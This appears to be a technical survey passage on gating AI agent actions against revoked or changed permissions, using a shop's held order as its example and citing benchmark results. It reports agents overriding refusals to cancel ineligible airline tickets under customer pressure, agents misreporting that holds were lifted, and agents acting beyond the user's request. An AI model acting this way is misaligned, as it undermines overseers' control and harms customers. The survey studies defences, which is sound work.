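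Coding agents also differ in how soon a new rule takes effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user changes Claude Code's permission rules while it is working, the change applies from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, users had to wait until the turn finished. Anthropic also specifies that a rule denying a tool applies even if a developer's own check has allowed the call. OpenAI's Codex scans its rule files at startup, and the instructions for adding a rule end with a restart, so a session that is already running may not apply a new rule forbidding a command.

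These rules govern what the agent may do in general, so Claude Code or Codex would not learn from them that a customer had cancelled an order for a lamp.

### Services that can't make the check

The shop can add a check to its own warehouse system, but not to an outside courier's. Suppose the courier accepts any valid booking from the shop's account and cannot make a booking conditional on an order's status. The agent can then book a collection for a lamp that the customer cancelled a second earlier.

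*Tracking State Footprints* notes that most outside services were built for people, who send few, mostly correct requests. When an agent makes a mistake, it can usually rely only on an identifier that stops the service from processing the same request twice and a second action that compensates for the first. The paper argues that services should accept an identifier for the whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it. How to pass the conditions for an action between arbitrary agents and services remains an open question.

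Until services offer such features, the shop can put its check in the last program it controls, and it has several ways to limit the damage:

| Method | What the shop needs | When a cancellation comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway with the only courier password | No other route to the courier | Once the gateway has authorized the booking |
| A final recheck before sending | Access to the current order | Once the recheck has read the order |
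| A short-lived reservation | An order service that issues it and a gateway that enforces its expiry | Once the order service has issued it |
| A booking the shop can cancel | A courier that accepts cancellations | Once the courier has carried out the booking |

A gateway that holds the password can still have outdated information. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) issues narrowly limited passwords for individual changes to cloud services, but it keeps a local copy of the list of revoked permissions for up to five seconds. When the researchers cut the connection to the revocation service, the broker refused every request as soon as that copy expired. Until then, it could have accepted a permission that somebody had just revoked.

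A final recheck usually leaves a much shorter gap, but nothing limits its length, because the program may stall after reading the order and before sending the booking. In Santos-Grueiro's timing tests, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was about 21 milliseconds when each worker had its own process and 342 milliseconds when sixteen workers shared one. A similar delay could occur between the recheck and the booking.

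A reservation limits that delay because the gateway won't send the booking after the reservation expires. But the courier doesn't check the reservation, so a booking sent in time can still wait in the courier's queue. For outside services, Peng and Wu suggest delaying changes such as cancellations by protecting the relevant record before sending the booking and releasing it only when the result is known. They leave designing and testing such a system to future work.

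### After the request has gone

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that rechecks the permission for a request and records the attempt in one step, then sends the request. A revocation before that step stops the request, but a later one can't recall it.

The reply may also get lost, in which case AID-Guard, like Agent libOS, treats the outcome as unknown. It won't issue a replacement until it has evidence that the first request has had no effect and never will. A service can supply that evidence if it lets the shop look up results and permanently cancel a request. With other services, the attempt stays open until a person or a procedure specific to the service settles it.

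Tong and colleagues tried this with two commercial services. They cancelled 30 payments before completion on the test version of Stripe, a payment service. Stripe rejected later attempts to complete them, and each replacement payment went through once. In another 30 trials, they sent the instructions to complete and to cancel a payment at the same time. The cancellation took effect every time, though they don't treat this as a guarantee from Stripe. With Resend, an email service, they cancelled ten scheduled messages and sent one replacement for each, with no duplicates. Resend prevents duplicates for only 24 hours, because it then discards the identifiers it uses to recognise repeated requests.

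Both services separate the request from its final effect, so a late cancellation can still prevent that effect. If the shop schedules the email about the lamp's delivery for ten minutes later, it can withdraw the email during that time. It can't withdraw an email sent immediately, however carefully the gateway checked the order first.

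## Can software tell what the current instruction permits?

A gate enforces only what the authoritative record contains. Suppose the shop's sales manager writes to the agent, "Hold off on the Berlin order for now." Even an atomic check in the warehouse system will let the order ship unless a person or program has recorded the hold in a form that software can compare with a dispatch request.

Conventional software mostly avoids the problem of working out what an instruction permits because administrators set permissions directly, for example by listing the operations each role may perform. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which receive their authority through ordinary language that is ambiguous and depends on context.

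### Turning the manager's message into a rule

Software has to do four things with the message about Berlin:

1. Authenticate the sender and confirm that this person may pause orders.
2. Decide whether the message adds to an earlier instruction, replaces it or withdraws it.
3. Identify the actions it affects.
4. Record the new version without erasing the old one.

A login can show that a message came from the manager's account, but the software also needs a record of who may pause which orders. It shouldn't rely on the agent's account of the conversation, because an agent can wrongly report that the manager has lifted the hold. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates that accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements.

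The second step is easy in some benchmarks. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests how well models follow changing constraints, the messages state whether new constraints add to the old ones or replace them. *Revisable by Design* sorts changes to a task into additions, restrictions and substitutions, and also tests cancellations and changes of priority. The manager's "Hold off for now" doesn't state how it changes the earlier instruction, and could be a restriction, a cancellation or a lower priority. If the software records a cancellation, the customer never gets the order, but if it records a lower priority, the agent may ship the order that afternoon after finishing its other work.

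The record also needs a way to express the decision. In the purchasing project that Zhang, Kweon and Han used for their main experiment, a step could be marked "to do", "blocked", "done" or "cancelled", but not "on hold". A developer could create a hold by adding a prerequisite, such as "manager releases the order", which would block the dispatch until somebody completed that prerequisite. The manager's message doesn't specify who may do that or when.

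A policy's conditions can be lost even when a language model identifies them correctly. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used a language model to fill in a form for each sentence of a policy, including any condition such as "after registration closes". Ordinary code then turned the forms into access rules. But the enforcing software's rule language can't express conditions, so the code writes them as comments, which have no effect. "The agent may ship to Berlin once the manager agrees" would become permission to ship to Berlin without the manager's agreement. The researchers also tested a stricter version that leaves out conditional permissions, so the software denies those actions.

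For the third step, the software has to work out which order the manager means. A customer in Berlin may have two orders open, or the shop may be restocking a Berlin branch. The hold clearly covers the dispatch, but it may also cover the payment and the delivery email. Other entries, such as a packing list for Friday's van, may repeat the old instruction. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built the DynaRev benchmark, revising one requirement could leave related wording in the others, so they had a model find and correct it. *When Context Changes* (2026) points out that a plan may also become invalid without containing any outdated wording. Finding such a plan requires a declared dependency.

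If the software overwrites "ship" with "hold", it loses the instruction it will need to restore when the hold ends. It can keep the full history without showing all of it to the model. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a small model sometimes kept obeying requirements after the user had withdrawn them, and did so more often when there were more requirements. The model stopped doing this when software maintained a list of the requirements still in force and gave it that list. The tests covered programming tasks of up to eight turns.

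The record should also include the original sentence. In Habib's system, every rule includes the identifier of the sentence it came from, so a reviewer can reread the original wording. A reviewer at the shop would then find "for now" in the manager's message even if the order's status couldn't record it.

### The matcher

Once the hold is in the record, software still has to recognise which requests the hold affects. If an employee writes "send Ms Vogel her lamps today", the software has to identify Ms Vogel as the customer in Berlin. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's system, a component called the matcher does this with one call to the agent's model on every turn. The call links the user's request to a step in the project and detects whether the user is ordering a finished step again.

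The gate scored high in the main experiment, where requests used standard wording and the matcher linked them to the correct step at least 99.7% of the time. When another model reworded the requests, that figure fell to about 97.6%, or roughly one misread request per 44-turn run. The success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives alone. Rewording did not significantly hurt agents that had only the conversation or a checklist, since neither depends on the matcher.

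In a typical failure, the matcher linked a request for an unfinished step to a finished one. The software reported that the step was already done, so the agent never did it. Zhang, Kweon and Han recommend that a gate show the user which step it has identified and ask when it can't identify one. The shop's software could reply that it had paused order 318 for Ms Vogel, so that the manager could correct any mistake.

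The models also made more mistakes recording changes than recording the original plan. They extracted the plan's dependencies and the later cancellations correctly at least 99.5% of the time. When the user changed what a step had to wait for, accuracy ranged from 81% to 98%, and the smaller model recorded a dropped prerequisite correctly only 68% of the time. These errors caused few runs to fail, but when the researchers deliberately corrupted the gate's record about twice per run, success fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

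### Results on an airline policy

Zhang, Kweon and Han also tested their gate on two of other researchers' benchmarks. The first was the airline part of τ²-bench. According to the airline's policy document, the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify. The agent's model, Qwen3-235B, turned the document into 16 rules that ordinary code could check against the booking database. It then attempted the 50 tasks twice under each of four arrangements, always with the policy document in its context.

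| What the agent had besides the policy | Success | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 26 |
| A display of what the rules allowed for each booking | 0.52 | 4 |
| A refusal that it could override by repeating the request | 0.49 | 8 |
| A gate | 0.54 | 0 |

The gate's gain of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.26. The three arrangements that used the rules were too close in success to rank, so much of the benefit may have come from working out the relevant facts for the agent. Only the gate stopped every violation. When the agent could override a refusal, it mostly did so to cancel tickets that didn't qualify, usually because the simulated customer was pressuring it.

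The same gate made no measurable difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 0.73 without it and 0.755 with it. Only 7 of this model's 200 attempts without the gate contained a change that the rules could catch. More often, it chose the wrong flight or payment method in a booking that the policy permitted. In the shop, a gate could stop an agent from shipping the Berlin order during the hold, but a rule about held orders wouldn't stop it from sending a different order to the wrong address.

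The rules varied between compilations. Those used in these tests would have allowed all 49 database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. A new compilation from the same document would have refused 10 of the 49, mainly because the model interpreted the document's rules on basic-economy tickets more strictly.

### Results when the gate had to judge free text

The airline rules depended on facts in a database, such as the age of a booking. PM-Bench, the second benchmark, requires more interpretation. Over a simulated week of 80 steps, an agent must carry out 81 planned tasks at the right moments. Some are due at a set time, and others when a short scene description mentions a certain event. Eleven messages during the week reschedule a task, change its trigger or cancel it.

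Here the matcher had to classify each task as due or not due. One version of the gate blocked any action the matcher had not classified as due. Another blocked only tasks that the record listed as done or cancelled. The scores below penalize both missed tasks and mistaken actions, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.67 | 0.63 |
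| A list of tasks and their triggers | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Messages naming the tasks that were due | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Those messages, plus a gate that relied on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Those messages, plus a gate that checked only the recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The smaller agent did worse with the gate that relied on the matcher's judgement than with no help. Its matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due, so the gate refused about 22 actions per run, including about 17 correct actions. A simple list worked best for the larger agent and tied for best for the smaller one. Every run used the same simulated week, though, so the ranking could differ with other material.

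The Berlin hold involves both kinds of check. Software can look up whether the order is on hold. To decide whether "for now" has ended, it may have to interpret an email from the customer about a delayed office move. PM-Bench suggests the shop should have the gate enforce the recorded status and a person decide when the hold ends.

### Rules written by developers

Developers can write the rules themselves. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which four handwritten gates raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. This method depends on how the developers interpret the policy and on someone updating the rules whenever it changes.

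Labour is the main drawback. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system that enforces policies through the operating system, estimates that an engineer's time costs about $11 per rule. A coding agent translated 607 policies for less than three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt before the software accepted them. Because software can accept a rule that forbids the wrong thing, two other agents reviewed all the policies, and people reviewed 100 of them.

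### Rules compiled by a language model

NOMOS gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong when a model writes the rules. Yu and colleagues had a small model, gemma-4-26B, extract rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench. As written, 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work properly. For example, the retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. Ordinary code found and repaired this fault by comparing the rule with the list of tools.

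Some faulty rules pass such checks. A telecom policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This test is less useful just after a policy changes. If the shop banned discounts yesterday, a correct new rule would block many of last month's legitimate discounts and could look just as faulty.

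With the repaired rules, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The compiled rules did not perform significantly worse than 16 handwritten ones. Developers still have to supply the conditions that rules can use, such as "the cabin is basic economy". Without a condition for orders on hold, for example, the compiler can't write a rule about them. The automatic checks also can't establish that a condition means the same as the policy sentence.

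Habib and colleagues check each rule's meaning with software that writes the rule back as an English sentence and a model that judges whether the original sentence supports it. This could catch a rule that allows access to a patient's whole record when the policy allows access only to the patient's identifier. The rules were faithful to 95.7% of the 714 sentences the researchers tested. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 whose rules had errors.

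*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a more lenient approach for an in-car assistant. If the compiler can't validate the action a rule requires, the rule becomes advice. That prevents invalid commands to the car, but a hold that became advice would no longer stop the Berlin order from shipping.

JevAct, described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), uses a language model to turn a policy into yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed a change, and code that checks facts in tool records. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions. An answer counts against an action only if Kev-27B gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If a proposed change fails, the agent receives feedback and can revise it twice. The next proposal then goes through without a check, so JevAct can't guarantee that it will block every forbidden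 action.

All eight agents tested on telecom tasks improved. The share of tasks they completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, although the gain disappeared in a test where a different model played the customer. On airline tasks, four of the six agents improved on the same measure and two got worse. Much of the airline benefit seems to have come from the code. In a single-attempt test with GPT-4.1, the code alone raised the success rate from 50% to 68%, the questions alone raised it to 57%, and the two together raised it to 72%.

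JevAct depends on the compiled questions and code to cover every relevant rule, and on Kev to answer the questions correctly. In a sample of 260 proposed changes, 101 were incorrect, but 42 of those failed none of the questions because the questions came from the policy, not the user's request. Shipping the Berlin order could be this kind of mistake, because company policy allows the shop to ship a paid order and only the manager's message forbids shipping this one.

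### Formally verified plans

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds mathematical proof. A model first translates the policy and the tool descriptions into logical formulas. People then compare these with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each benchmark. One formula requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. For each task, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies the formulas.

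Because the agent may depart from a verified plan, Soteria also checks every tool call against the formulas just before the call runs. In tests without this check, agents with verified plans still committed 12 violations with one model and 22 with another, over 50 airline tasks each. If a call is refused, the plan helps the agent recover by showing which permitted steps remain.

The full system committed no violations on 207 tasks with any of four models. It completed 60% to 88% of airline tasks, depending on the model, while the best alternative with each model completed 30% to 56%. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files and documents, the full system completed at most 18.6%.

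"No violations" means that the agents broke none of the formulas, some of which were wrong at first. He and colleagues corrected several formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. The proofs also assume that each tool behaves as its description states. If nobody had added the hold, a plan to ship the Berlin order could satisfy every formula taken from the company's policy.

### Conflicting instructions and standing permissions

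Suppose the customer in Berlin now writes to the agent, "Please ship my order today." The message is genuine and more recent than the manager's, but a customer probably can't lift a hold the manager imposed. If the software keeps only the newest instruction, the agent will ship the order anyway.

Models handle conflicting instructions poorly. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with instructions that contradicted each other. The models followed the first instruction in 72% to 95% of cases when both were in the same message, and in 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. At most 2.92% of the replies pointed out the conflict or hedged. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts among instructions with up to 12 levels of authority, and even leading models handled only about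 40% of the tasks correctly.

The shop can avoid relying on the model by recording who made each entry and who may change it. The customer's message would then lead to a question for the manager, and the hold would stay in place in the meantime. Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiments don't test this arrangement because they left out conflicting obligations and instructions that expire.

An agent's standing permissions can also allow actions that its current instruction does not. The shop's agent has general access to the courier's booking system, so a check of that permission alone would let it ship the Berlin order. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the example of an office assistant that can use a person's calendar, email and messages. The person asks it only to find free times in the calendar. If the assistant also searches email, each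 tool call is within its standing permissions but outside the request. The gate therefore needs a record of the current task as well as the agent's standing permissions.

People often avoid deciding in advance what an agent may do. In the user study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent and chose "ask" for most of them. When the agent later asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request. A record of those approvals would be accurate, but it would cover more than the users had first asked for.

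### Identity checks that should have ended

The record can be out of date even when the software reads it correctly. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. The compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra check. An automatic feed delivered the new document, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept demanding the extra check from applicants who no longer needed it.

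Internal auditors found the problem after the system's own monitoring missed it. The software selected the newest approved policy, which was still the old one. Guda and colleagues also prove that their audit procedure passes a case only if the agent used an approved policy that was in effect at the time, but the proof assumes the recorded status of each policy is correct.

The account of the approval step is inconsistent. In one passage, the step causes the delay, but in another, the company introduces it after the failure as a fix. Without the step, a mistaken or forged document could change the agents' behaviour immediately.

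The proposed remedy keeps the approval step, but the dates set by the compliance team, not the date of approval, would determine which policy is in force. If a newer policy is awaiting approval, the software would treat the current one as about to be replaced and send the affected cases to a person.

The shop could treat the manager's message the same way, pausing anything that might be the Berlin order until somebody confirms the new entry. This works only if the change reaches the software in some form. If the manager mentions the hold to a colleague on the phone and nobody writes it down, the record still permits the dispatch, so the gate will allow it.

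## How much legitimate work does enforcement block or delay?

A gate that refused every request would stop the shop's agent from shipping a cancelled lamp, but it would also block every legitimate order. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what can be achieved by a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can't see what the program would have done next.

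Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. Once a sequence of steps breaks such a rule, every continuation of that sequence breaks it too. A rule against shipping a cancelled lamp is a safety property, because nothing the agent does later changes the fact that the lamp shipped.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "every customer who pays gets a lamp." A customer who has paid and received nothing may still get the lamp tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's version of this example, the monitor stops a paid seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, a gate that refuses a wrong dispatch can't supply the right one.

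A deadline such as "ship within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the program.

A stricter rule still blocks everything the original rule prohibited, but Schneider warns that it may also block acceptable behaviour. Schneider also considers notifying the program of a refusal instead of halting it, so that it can try a different step. Most gates for agents work this way, so the amount of work they block depends partly on how the agent responds.

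### One wrong action stopped, 37 correct ones withheld

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, score a safeguard on both what it blocks and what it lets through. Each of their tests pairs a prohibited action with an authorized one that the task requires. D is 1 if the prohibited action happens, and A is 1 if the authorized action happens. The score is

C = (1 − D) × A

so a gate that refuses everything scores 0.

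In one experiment, the policy on an action changed from "deny" to "allow" or the reverse while a team of two to eight agents was working. The researchers evaluated each arrangement 240 times. In half of those evaluations, the current policy authorized an action that the task required.

| Arrangement | Wrong actions, out of 240 | Required actions completed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used their old copy of the policy | 120 | 0 |
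| Agents reread the policy before proposing an action | 1 | 120 |
| Agents reread the policy, and a version gate checked the proposal | 0 | 83 |

Rereading the policy prevented all but one wrong action. The gate stopped that one but also withheld 37 correct actions. Every proposal was valid under the policy version that its agent had read, but the gate also checked the recorded links between the proposal and its sources, and whether the proposal matched the exact action. Only 170 of the 240 proposals passed, so the gate apparently refused correct actions because of faulty records.

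On these figures, the gate is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more harm than 37 missed ones. That may be true of a large bank transfer, but probably not of controlling a lamp. But one wrong action is not enough to estimate a rate, and rereading would do worse if the policy often changed after the agents had checked it.

In a separate set of 240 evaluations, the agents submitted proposals based on the old policy. The gate refused them all, so none of the 120 required actions happened. The agents then received a message describing the mismatch and had one chance to correct the proposal. They tried every time, but no new proposal passed all the checks. Agents that read the current policy before writing a proposal completed all 120 required actions.

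### How often the software has to ask

An agent that loses an approval can ask for a new one, but each request takes somebody's time. Wang and colleagues measured this with ClosureBench, the controlled test they built for the Authorization Closure Graph. They took 13 changes that an agent had proposed in recorded customer-service conversations and surrounded each with artificial facts and permissions. They then created 936 cases by altering those facts and permissions, for example by withdrawing an approval or revising a detail that several permissions shared. They fixed the user's answers in advance.

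Each method could obtain only a limited number of missing facts and approvals. The table shows the percentage of cases that ended correctly without an unauthorized action.

| Method | No answers | 1 answer | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old approvals | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Start every final check without earlier approvals | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
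| Reset every approval after a change | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 58.3 | 79.2 |
| Reset only affected approvals, but request every missing item | 37.5 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Reset only affected approvals and request only what is necessary | 37.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Reusing old approvals led to unauthorized actions in 702 cases. In 585 of those, the user would have approved the action if asked. Making more user answers available didn't help this method because it never requested any.

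Resetting every approval prevented unauthorized actions but used up the answers on permissions that the change hadn't affected. Some cases had eight branches, each with its own approval, so four answers were far too few, and the method scored no better with four than with none. Starting every check from scratch also scored 25% with four answers. It carried out no actions, and scored 25% only because refusal was the correct outcome in a quarter of the cases.

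Selective invalidation left unaffected approvals in place. Requesting only what was necessary then raised the score from 69.4% to 91.7%, because the software could work out some missing items from others.

ClosureBench overstates the benefit for ordinary work because some of its cases contain up to 48 successive updates. The full system safely completed 72% of the airline tasks, averaged across three models. Versions that reset every approval, requested every missing item, or did both averaged about 65%.

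### Milliseconds and expired reservations

The check is usually fast. Santos-Grueiro timed the full process, in which CommitGate accepted a request, the approval service issued a reservation and the ticket service used it to write a change. The median was about 47 to 57 milliseconds, depending on the computers. CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy to the same evidence. The comparison didn't include a path with no check, so it measures only the delay added by CommitGate's design.

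Even the full 57 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to respond. In the live tests from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, the median model call took about 600 milliseconds.

A reservation that expires too soon can block legitimate work. When sixteen workers in separate processes changed separate tickets, about 96% of attempts succeeded with 100-millisecond reservations, and nearly all succeeded with 300-millisecond reservations. When the workers shared one process, almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired before its worker could use it.

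Longer reservations didn't help when all sixteen workers tried to change the same ticket. Even with ten-second reservations, only one in sixteen attempts (6.25%) succeeded, because the first write raised the ticket's version number and the other fifteen reservations still named the old version. With four workers, 25% succeeded.

Santos-Grueiro counted single attempts, so a refused worker might have succeeded on a later try. But if all sixteen workers kept trying until they succeeded, and one succeeded in each round, they would need 136 attempts in total. Software could perhaps handle that many, but it would be too many if a manager had to approve each one.

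The fifteen refusals are desirable if sixteen agents are trying to sell a shop's last lamp, but they only waste work if the agents are adding separate notes to a customer's file.

### When to check and when to announce

Just before an agent acts, PlanFence asks the owners of the relevant records for the current versions. The alternative is to announce every change to every agent as it happens, so that agents already have the current versions when they act. A test with five agents compared the two approaches, using recorded decisions and the delays of a real mobile network. The table shows the median time agents spent on coordination per protected action.

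| Changes per protected action | PlanFence | Announcing every change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 143 ms | 52 ms |
| 1 | 237 ms | 187 ms |
| 4 | 231 ms | 403 ms |
| 16 | 227 ms | 1,196 ms |

PlanFence runs a check even when nothing has changed, so announcing changes adds less overhead when changes are rare. When changes are frequent, agents receive many announcements between actions, whereas PlanFence needs only the latest version. The researchers suggest announcing changes when there is at most one per action and using PlanFence otherwise.

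They also give a formula for the amount of data sent. Let ρ be the number of changes per action, N the number of agents, d the number of records the action depends on, and ν the number of times PlanFence checks them. If c_q is the data needed for one query and c_h the data needed for one announcement, PlanFence sends less when

ρ > νd × c_q / ((N − 1) × c_h)

A larger team therefore favours PlanFence, because each announcement has to reach more agents. Actions that depend on many records favour announcements.

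Sending announcements less often reduces the delay but lets outdated plans through. At four changes per action, the longest interval tested cut the delay from 403 to 61 milliseconds, but 291 of 330 actions were based on outdated information.

PlanFence also uses less data because it checks only the records relevant to each action. It used about 8.1 kibibytes (KiB) per action whether the agents shared 8 records or 128. Checking every shared record took 16.4 KiB with 8 records and 81.7 KiB with 128. The saving disappeared when an action depended on all 8 records.

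Checking only the relevant records can also determine whether an action happens at all. In one test, replanning took a simulated two seconds while records changed twice a second. PlanFence blocked all 30 actions when the changes affected records the plan depended on, and allowed all 30 when they affected unrelated records.

### Changes to fields the agent never read

Enforcement can block a legitimate action when an unrelated change raises the version number. Suppose a manager approves a discount on a lamp at version 1 of the order, and a colleague then corrects a spelling mistake in an internal note. The correction moves the order to version 2, so a gate that compares whole-order versions refuses the discount.

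In Santos-Grueiro's larger LangChain test, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so changes to fields that the agents hadn't read caused 16 refusals across the five models. The gate enforced its policy correctly, but the policy was broader than the approvals needed. In another test, an HTTP If-Match check on the whole ticket refused a harmless change because somebody had added a comment.

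*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a paper about commands to industrial equipment, gives a formula for these unnecessary refusals. Let λ be the rate of changes that raise the version number, and Δ the time between the gate's two readings of it. If changes arrive at random and independently of the action, the chance of refusing a valid action is

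1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose ten minutes pass between reading the order and dispatching the lamp. The chance of an unnecessary refusal depends on what the version number covers:

| What raises the version number | Assumed rate of change | Chance of refusing a valid dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the shop's database | Once a minute | More than 99.9% |
| Any change to the order | Once an hour | 15.4% |
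| A change in whether the order may ship | Once a day | 0.7% |

Longer waits for human approval raise this chance. By the same formula, if the manager takes an hour instead of ten minutes, the chance in the middle row rises to 63%.

### What agents do after a refusal

An agent whose request is refused may find a permitted way to finish, repeat the request or give up. Santos-Grueiro's service tasks included 42 runs per model in which the agent could recover after the change, for example by reading a new version or waiting for an unfinished step. In another 66, the owner had withdrawn permission without replacing it, so the correct response was to stop.

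Each model had 42 recoverable runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30 of them with valid permission, Claude Fable 5 completed 29, Gemma completed 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 16, and Qwen completed 9. Fable's provider refused to answer in its other 13 runs. Sonnet obeyed every notice in the same study but completed fewer than half of its recoverable runs, so an agent that stops reliably may still be poor at finding a permitted alternative.

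In the coding trials on OpenHands, the agents fixed old bugs in a program, tested the changes and tried to publish them to the live system. Their instructions were to publish to staging instead if they lost approval for the live system. Staging is a separately approved system where developers try out software before releasing it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs in which the owner silently revoked approval for the live release and the release service enforced the revocation. After the service refused the live release, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. In 12 runs with no revocation, the service used the same enforcement and let every release through to the live system.

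These results show that capable agents can follow a fallback plan, but not that they would have thought of one. Qwen and Gemma provide little evidence either way because they published in only 2 of their 32 runs. They usually ran out of steps first, even when nobody had revoked anything.

Refusals are also more useful when the agent can look up what changed. In the LangChain test, Qwen repeated refused writes and completed the task in three of five recoverable cases. Each of the other models reread the ticket first in five of six cases and completed the task in four or five. The agents in *Deny Without Disabling* had only one chance to rewrite a proposal, and the rewrite had to match the current policy version and its recorded sources exactly.

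### How finely to divide permissions

The evidence favours tying each permission to the facts that justify a particular action, rather than to a whole database or service. Under the rule in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), an agent may submit a proposal based on old information if the records that govern the action are still current. If any of those records has changed, a matching version number for the whole system isn't enough.

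Controls based on broad categories can block legitimate work along with prohibited actions. In another experiment, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues gave agents two values of the same kind but allowed them to release only one. A review that considered only the kind of information usually withheld both values, and it never allowed the authorized release while blocking the prohibited one. When the system identified the exact value and enforced its permission in ordinary code, it handled both correctly about 99% of the time.

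Dividing permissions too finely creates the opposite risk, because the gate doesn't check any fact that the policy leaves out. The shop could reasonably exclude internal notes from the check before dispatch. But if it also excluded customer messages, the gate could let the lamp ship even after the customer wrote, "Hold off on the lamp, my sister may have bought me one."

How much the check covers should therefore depend on how disruptive a refusal is. If the agent can recover by rereading the order, the shop can include customer messages and anything else that might matter, and accept some unnecessary refusals. If every refusal sends a manager another request, the shop should limit the check to the order's status, contents, price and address, and have software flag new customer messages for review. Payments justify a broader check even when refusals are disruptive. Li and colleagues likewise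 always repeat the authorization check for payments and other high-risk actions.
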